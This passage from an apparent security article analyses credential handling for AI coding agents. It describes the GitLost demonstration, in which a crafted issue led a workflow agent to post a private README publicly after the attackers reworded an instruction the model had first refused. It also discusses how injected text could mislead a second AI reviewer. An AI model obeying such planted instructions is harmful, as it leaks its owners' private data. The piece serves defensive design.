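- Missing attribution, where a service can't distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, or tell who authorised them.

Ganesan argues that vaults and proxies solve only part of the first problem, because the secret they hide is still a bearer token. His design borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on many websites. Each passkey works only on the site it was created for, and the browser identifies the site, so a fake site can't trick the user into logging in. But a person must approve each use of a passkey.

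In the proposed design, a background program called the authenticator runs outside the agent's reach. It keeps a separate key for each service in the computer's security chip, which doesn't let anyone export the key. The owner uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, a list of the services and actions the agent may use, with an expiry date. A push would then work roughly like this:

1. The agent asks to push. The program that launched the agent, not the model, identifies the service from the live connection.
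2. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate.
3. If the mandate requires approval for this action, the owner receives a description of it, for example on a phone, and approves it with a passkey.
4. The authenticator signs a statement that names the service, the action and the mandate, and records whether a person approved this particular action.
5. The service checks the statement and issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

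The authenticator also keeps a signed log of what it allowed and refused. For git, the paper covers access to remote repositories but doesn't define a format for commit signatures. The record of human approval would be useful in those signatures too, because a reader could tell a commit that a person had approved from one that the agent made within its general permission. GitHub's Verified mark can't show that difference.

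Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, and the paper's evaluation includes no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack. He compared the design with the five incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained the other two, but he describes these judgements as qualitative.

At least one of them looks optimistic. He counts the Nx theft as blocked because the script would have found no credentials on disk. That would be true only if every service the developer used had adopted the scheme. The script also took other files, such as cryptocurrency wallets.

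The authenticator is meant to refuse requests from programs that it didn't launch, directly or indirectly. But if the agent installs a compromised package, the package's script descends from the agent and would pass this check. The script could then do anything the mandate allows without fresh approval. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, and that people may approve prompts without reading them. The security chip would stop a thief from copying the key, as ssh-agent forwarding already does for code in the sandbox. Most of the additional protection would therefore depend on how narrowly the owner writes the mandate.

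### Should agents sign under their own identity?

If agents don't sign their commits, anyone with a push token can impersonate an agent by copying its author name. Signing under a separate identity prevents this and lets investigators find everything a compromised agent committed. It also lets agents work in projects that require signatures without using a person's key.

The opposing argument is that a signature should mean someone takes responsibility for the code, which an agent can't do. Vazquez-Elsayed, in *Signed Agent Commits Prove Authorship, Not Correctness*, warns that teams already confuse "signed" with "safe". He writes for Tenki, which publishes the post under its code review heading and so has an interest in the point, but the change he describes is real. Until April, projects that required signed commits could not accept Copilot's commits without a person stepping in. Now they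 can, so teams that relied on the requirement as an informal check have lost that check.

Requiring a person to sign each commit would restore the check only if that person reads the code. If a developer signs 40 agent commits at the end of the day without reading them, the signatures prove little more than automatic ones would. A person's signature also hides the agent's part in the work unless the commit message mentions it, so investigators would later have less evidence.

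It is better to let agents sign under their own identity and to require human approval through a separate rule. GitHub can require an approving review before a branch accepts a pull request, regardless of who signed the commits. This works best if the agent has its own account. Lee's agent opens pull requests with his token, so they appear as his, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. A developer who works alone could use the rule only if the agent had a separate account.

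Human signatures are more valuable on releases, which are rare enough for someone to check each one. A signed tag identifies one commit and therefore the exact state of every file. Lee's settings have the sandbox sign both commits and tags with the agent's key. Projects whose users rely on signed releases would do better to leave automatic tag signing off and have a person sign each release tag with a hardware key.

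## When an agent misuses access it cannot read: GitLost

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox stops an attacker from copying it, but an attacker who can direct the agent may not need a copy. In July 2026, Noma Security's research team, Noma Labs, showed that an agent would publish a file from a private repository after reading a public issue. The researchers called the flaw GitLost. The agent used access that the workflow's owner had given it, so the attack didn't require stealing a token.

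### What Noma demonstrated

The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub launched in 2026. A team writes instructions in plain language, and the product turns them into a GitHub Actions workflow that runs Claude, Copilot or another agent.

Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and description and could reply with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

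The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of one public and one private repository and posted them in a comment that anyone could read.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the instruction when it appeared by itself, but followed it once Noma reworded it as a continuation of the existing task. As in the Nx attack, the model refused one wording but followed another. Levi tried several variations and does not give a success rate.

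Only a README leaked, and all the repositories belonged to Noma. At a real company, a workflow with the same access could have reached every private repository its token covered. Some of that code would probably contain passwords, as the private repositories exposed in the Nx attack did. An attacker who had no stolen credentials at the start could therefore obtain some this way.

Levi writes in the summary that an "unauthenticated attacker" could do this, which is slightly too strong. Opening an issue requires a GitHub account, and this attack also depended on automation to assign the issue, which outsiders normally can't do. Levi reports that the attack worked with other triggers as well.

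### Three conditions for the leak

Someone must have given this workflow a broader token than the usual GITHUB_TOKEN, which covers only one repository. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma asked GitHub to warn in its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, which fits that explanation.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, from May 2025, discusses the similar incident that Ganesan describes, a demonstration by Invariant Labs. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitLost had the same combination a year later, and removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak.

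| Condition | In GitLost | How to remove it | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The issue | Show the agent only text from trusted authors | Automatic replies to strangers |
| Private data | A token that covered private repositories | Limit the agent to one repository, or to public ones | Answers that draw on other private projects |
| A way out | The public comment | Require a person to approve each comment | Immediate replies |

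GitHub has a setting, the integrity filter, that hides issues, comments and pull requests from the agent if their authors aren't trusted enough. GitHub says that in public repositories, the filter by default accepts issues and comments only from the repository's owners, members and collaborators.

Levi doesn't mention this filter, and it may have failed to stop the attack for several reasons. The researchers owned the test repositories, so if they opened the issue from an account with a role there, the filter would have let the issue through. The filter also works on what the agent requests from GitHub, so it may not cover text that the workflow puts directly into the prompt. Or GitHub may have introduced the default after Noma's test. So the demonstration is good evidence of what the agent would do with a malicious issue, but weaker evidence that a stranger could get such an issue to the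 agent under today's defaults.

The default is less protective of private data, because the agent can read every repository its token can access unless the workflow's author sets a limit. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* shows how to restrict an agent to one named repository, and notes that filtering can only narrow a token's access.

GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish. The Next Web reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register and had not added the suggested warning by the time of its article. A narrower token would have prevented the leak without any change to the model, so Expert Insights is more accurate in calling the workflow misconfigured than The Next Web is in concluding that GitLost has no code fix. That conclusion may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue. GitHub could still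 do more about the configuration, for example by refusing to build a workflow that reads private repositories and replies publicly to strangers.

### Hardy's compiler

The agent in GitLost was a confused deputy. Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

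Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

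Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in SYSX, and no way to specify which one applied to which file. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved this. Banning all names in SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

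| Hardy's compiler | A coding agent behind a proxy |
|---|---|
| The user who names an output file | The stranger who writes an issue |
| The compiler | The agent, which chooses the request, together with the proxy, which supplies the authority |
| The licence to write anywhere in SYSX | The token that the proxy attaches |
| The statistics file, which the compiler needed | The repository that the agent is meant to work on |
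| The billing file | Another private repository |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's licence | GitHub, which checks the token |

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no such capability to give, so the compiler could not overwrite that file by mistake.

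On this principle, an agent that handles a stranger's issue would get access only to what the stranger could already read. GitHub's option to limit an agent to public repositories comes close to that. Similarly, a session credential that works for only one repository gives the agent no authority over any other, whatever instructions the issue contains.

Hardy's team later let the compiler choose which authority to use for each file. This worked in simple cases because the compiler's code always distinguished the user's file from the statistics file. Agents are harder to protect this way because a language model can't reliably separate the maintainer's instructions from the stranger's text. If an agent had two tokens, an injected instruction could cause it to use the wrong one. The limit on its access therefore has to be set before the agent starts, or enforced by a proxy that the agent can't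 change.

### The case against hiding the credential

A sceptic could say that a proxy which signs, pushes or calls an API on request gives a compromised agent the full effect of the credential. An attacker who can get a back door pushed, a package released or a private file published doesn't need to see the token. A short session doesn't stop an attacker who is prepared, as the TanStack attacker was, and a forged signature stays valid after the session ends.

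Hiding the credential could also increase the risk. The malicious requests come from the expected machine under the expected identity, so they may attract less attention than a login from an unknown address. Owners who believe a hidden token is safe may also give it permissions they wouldn't give to a token the agent could read.

GitLost is good evidence for this view. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the system's designers wanted agents to have no access to secrets. The design keeps GitHub tokens in a separate container and has another proxy add the model API key. The private README still leaked. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also warns against treating the model proxy as a barrier to code already running in the agent's container, presumably because that code can send requests through it too.

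The objection holds for any action the proxy permits. But access through a proxy, unlike a copied token, works only from within the session and ends with it. If the Nx attacker had controlled a sandboxed agent but had no copy of its token, they would have had to do everything while the session was running, instead of coming back two days later.

A proxy can also block actions that the token would allow. The proxy in Claude Code on the web rejects API requests about repositories outside the session, so it would have blocked the request for a second repository's README unless the developer had attached that repository.

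The proxy can also record and stop misuse. GitHub logs network connections, requests to the model and calls to outside tools, each at a different boundary. After a leak, an investigator could use these logs to see which repositories the agent had read. If a thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere, the only traces are in the service's own logs, where they may look like the owner's activity.

These advantages did not keep Noma's private README from leaking. One short run was enough, the workflow permitted both the reading and the comment, and logging can't undo a disclosure after people have read it. But an attacker with a copy of the same token could have quietly downloaded every private repository it covered, for as long as it worked. Through the agent, the attacker had to request each file in public and collect it from a public comment. Hiding the credential therefore reduced how much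 an attacker could steal, but only narrower access could have prevented the leak.

### A colleague's credential in a shared vault

An authorised user can also exploit a confused deputy without prompt injection. The shared vaults in Claude Managed Agents, which hi120ki criticised in a review, are an example.

Suppose Ana stores her Slack token in a vault for an agent that summarises her team's messages. Her colleague Ben has an API key for the same workspace. Ben could start a session that uses Ana's vault and tell the agent to read her private channels or post a message. He would never see the token, and Slack would record the activity as Ana's.

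In Hardy's terms, the proxy that fetches the token is the deputy. It lets the session use the vault, but apparently doesn't check whether the person who started the session may act for Ana. Encrypting the vault or hiding the token more thoroughly would not help, because Ben uses the system as it was built.

Managed Agents was in beta when hi120ki reviewed it, and Anthropic may have restricted the use of vaults since. A customer can check by storing a worthless test credential through one account and trying to use it in a session started with a colleague's key. Unless that attempt fails, it is safest to assume that everyone with API access can use every credential in the workspace's vaults. Teams that shouldn't share access would need separate workspaces, and a shared agent should have its own Slack account instead of Ana's.

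### One pull request through separate jobs

GitHub Agentic Workflows deals with the confused deputy problem mainly by limiting the agent to proposing changes. Other jobs then check each proposal, and one of them has permission to carry it out.

Suppose a maintainer reports that a calendar app shows the wrong date to users in Tokyo, and a workflow asks an agent to propose a fix. Based on *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the proposal would go through these steps.

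1. GitHub checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has the required role. It also cleans the text of the issue, for example by removing links to sites that aren't on an approved list.
2. The agent's job downloads the repository. The agent fixes the date function and commits the change to this local copy. It can read from GitHub but can't push.
3. The agent calls a tool to request a pull request. The tool doesn't contact GitHub, but saves the title and description in a structured file. The workflow exports the commits as a patch, a text file that lists the added and removed lines.
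4. The workflow searches the saved files for its own secrets and masks any it finds.
5. A detection job passes the files to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, back doors and forbidden changes. This job has no write access either. If the second agent reports a threat, the workflow stops.
6. A job with write access applies fixed limits. By default it accepts one pull request per run, with at most 100 changed files and a patch of at most one megabyte. It refuses changes to protected files, which include package manifests, agent instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and everything in the .github folder.
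7. The same job applies the patch to a new branch based on the latest version of the code, pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request. A person then decides whether to merge it.

The job with write access receives only a patch and a few fields of text from the agent. A hijacked agent can put anything in the patch, but it can't make the job push to main or delete a branch. If the maintainer has required draft pull requests, the agent can't turn off that setting.

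The new pull request also doesn't start the project's CI jobs by default, so the agent's code doesn't run where CI secrets are available until someone has looked at it. This closes the easiest path from push access to those secrets. Maintainers can supply an extra token that starts CI automatically, which saves time but reopens the path.

### What the checks can and cannot catch

The fixed rules work reliably for anything a program can recognise from a file's name, its size or an exact string, but they can't establish whether a change is right.

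| Proposal from a hijacked agent | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A change to a workflow file | The fixed rules refuse it |
| Fifty pull requests in one run | The fixed rules accept only one |
| The workflow's own API key, copied exactly | The search for secrets masks it |
| The same key with a few characters altered | The search misses it, though the second agent may notice |
| One changed line that weakens a login check | The fixed rules allow it, so the second agent or a reviewer has to notice |
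| A private README in a public comment | The fixed rules allow it if the workflow may read the file and post comments |

The altered key is realistic, because Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action used that trick. It matters less here than in an ordinary CI job, since the agent shouldn't have the key. But the search covers only secrets that the workflow uses. A database password that someone committed to a private repository isn't one of those, so the agent could copy it into a comment without triggering the mask.

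Changing an ordinary script that a workflow runs can also do as much harm as changing the workflow file, as in the Nextcloud repository that the wfx-loot attacker altered. The protected list might not include such a script. The default that keeps CI from starting would delay the damage until someone merged the change.

The second AI agent is meant to catch what fixed rules can't, and it probably stops some clumsy attacks. But by default it uses the same AI model provider as the first agent, so the two may have similar weaknesses. It also reads material the attacker may have influenced, so a carefully written patch could contain instructions for the second agent as well. *Security Architecture* gives no detection rate. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to this step, which don't follow instructions hidden in a patch but detect only predefined patterns.

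The last row of the table essentially describes GitLost. Levi doesn't mention the detection job, so it isn't clear whether it ran and approved the comment. In any case, separate write jobs mainly defend against unwanted changes, and the harm in GitLost came from reading. GitHub acknowledges in general terms that the staged checks don't protect against a "mis-allocation of permissions". If the workflow is allowed to read private repositories and reply in public, a comment that quotes a private file breaks none of its rules.

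These defaults may change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, is still a working draft.

### Scopes, approvals and branch rules

Maintainers can limit the remaining misuse by narrowing the agent's access for each task, asking a person to approve certain actions, or protecting important branches. These controls stop different kinds of harm, and their drawbacks appear at different times.

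| Control | Effect on GitLost | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | Prevents it | Bad changes within the permitted repository | Setup, and tasks that fail because the access was too narrow |
| Human approval before an action | Prevents it if the person notices | Harm that looks routine | A delay for every action, and fatigue |
| Branch protection | None | Leaks, comments, and anything else that doesn't change the branch | A delay for every change to the branch |

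Narrow access is the easiest control to run. Somebody has to decide in advance which repositories a task needs, but after that the agent works without interruption unless the guess was wrong. For example, an agent fixing a bug in one project may discover that the cause is in a private library, and then it has to stop until someone extends its access. That is still much better than giving every workflow access to the whole organisation in case one of them needs it.

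Branch protection takes more time, because each change to the protected branch waits for a reviewer. Most teams already review pull requests from people, so the extra work is mainly reviewing the additional ones from agents. Teams have to set the rule on GitHub itself, because Anthropic's git proxy no longer limits which branches a session can update.

Human approval is the most flexible control, but it is also the one most easily weakened by too many requests. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the reviewer needs 80 minutes. The ironPeak author spent half a second on each of Claude Code's commands. At that rate, all 40 approvals take 20 seconds and provide almost no protection. A team that can't spare 80 minutes would do better to require fewer approvals than to rush through them all.

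*Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026) reports that in July GitHub previewed a feature that lets automations attach a reason and a confidence level to proposed changes to issues and send uncertain ones to a person. This may save reviewers time, but a hijacked agent can write a convincing reason and claim high confidence. The reviewer therefore needs to see the actual change, and a fixed rule has to determine which changes require approval. The preview covers actions such as adding labels and closing issues, but the article doesn't list comments.

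Approval is most useful for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a package, merging a change to a workflow file or publishing something from a private repository. A maintainer could let an agent that can read only public code answer issues freely, but require approval for every public comment from an agent that can read a private repository. In GitLost, a reviewer would have seen the contents of a private file in a reply to an unfamiliar sales executive.
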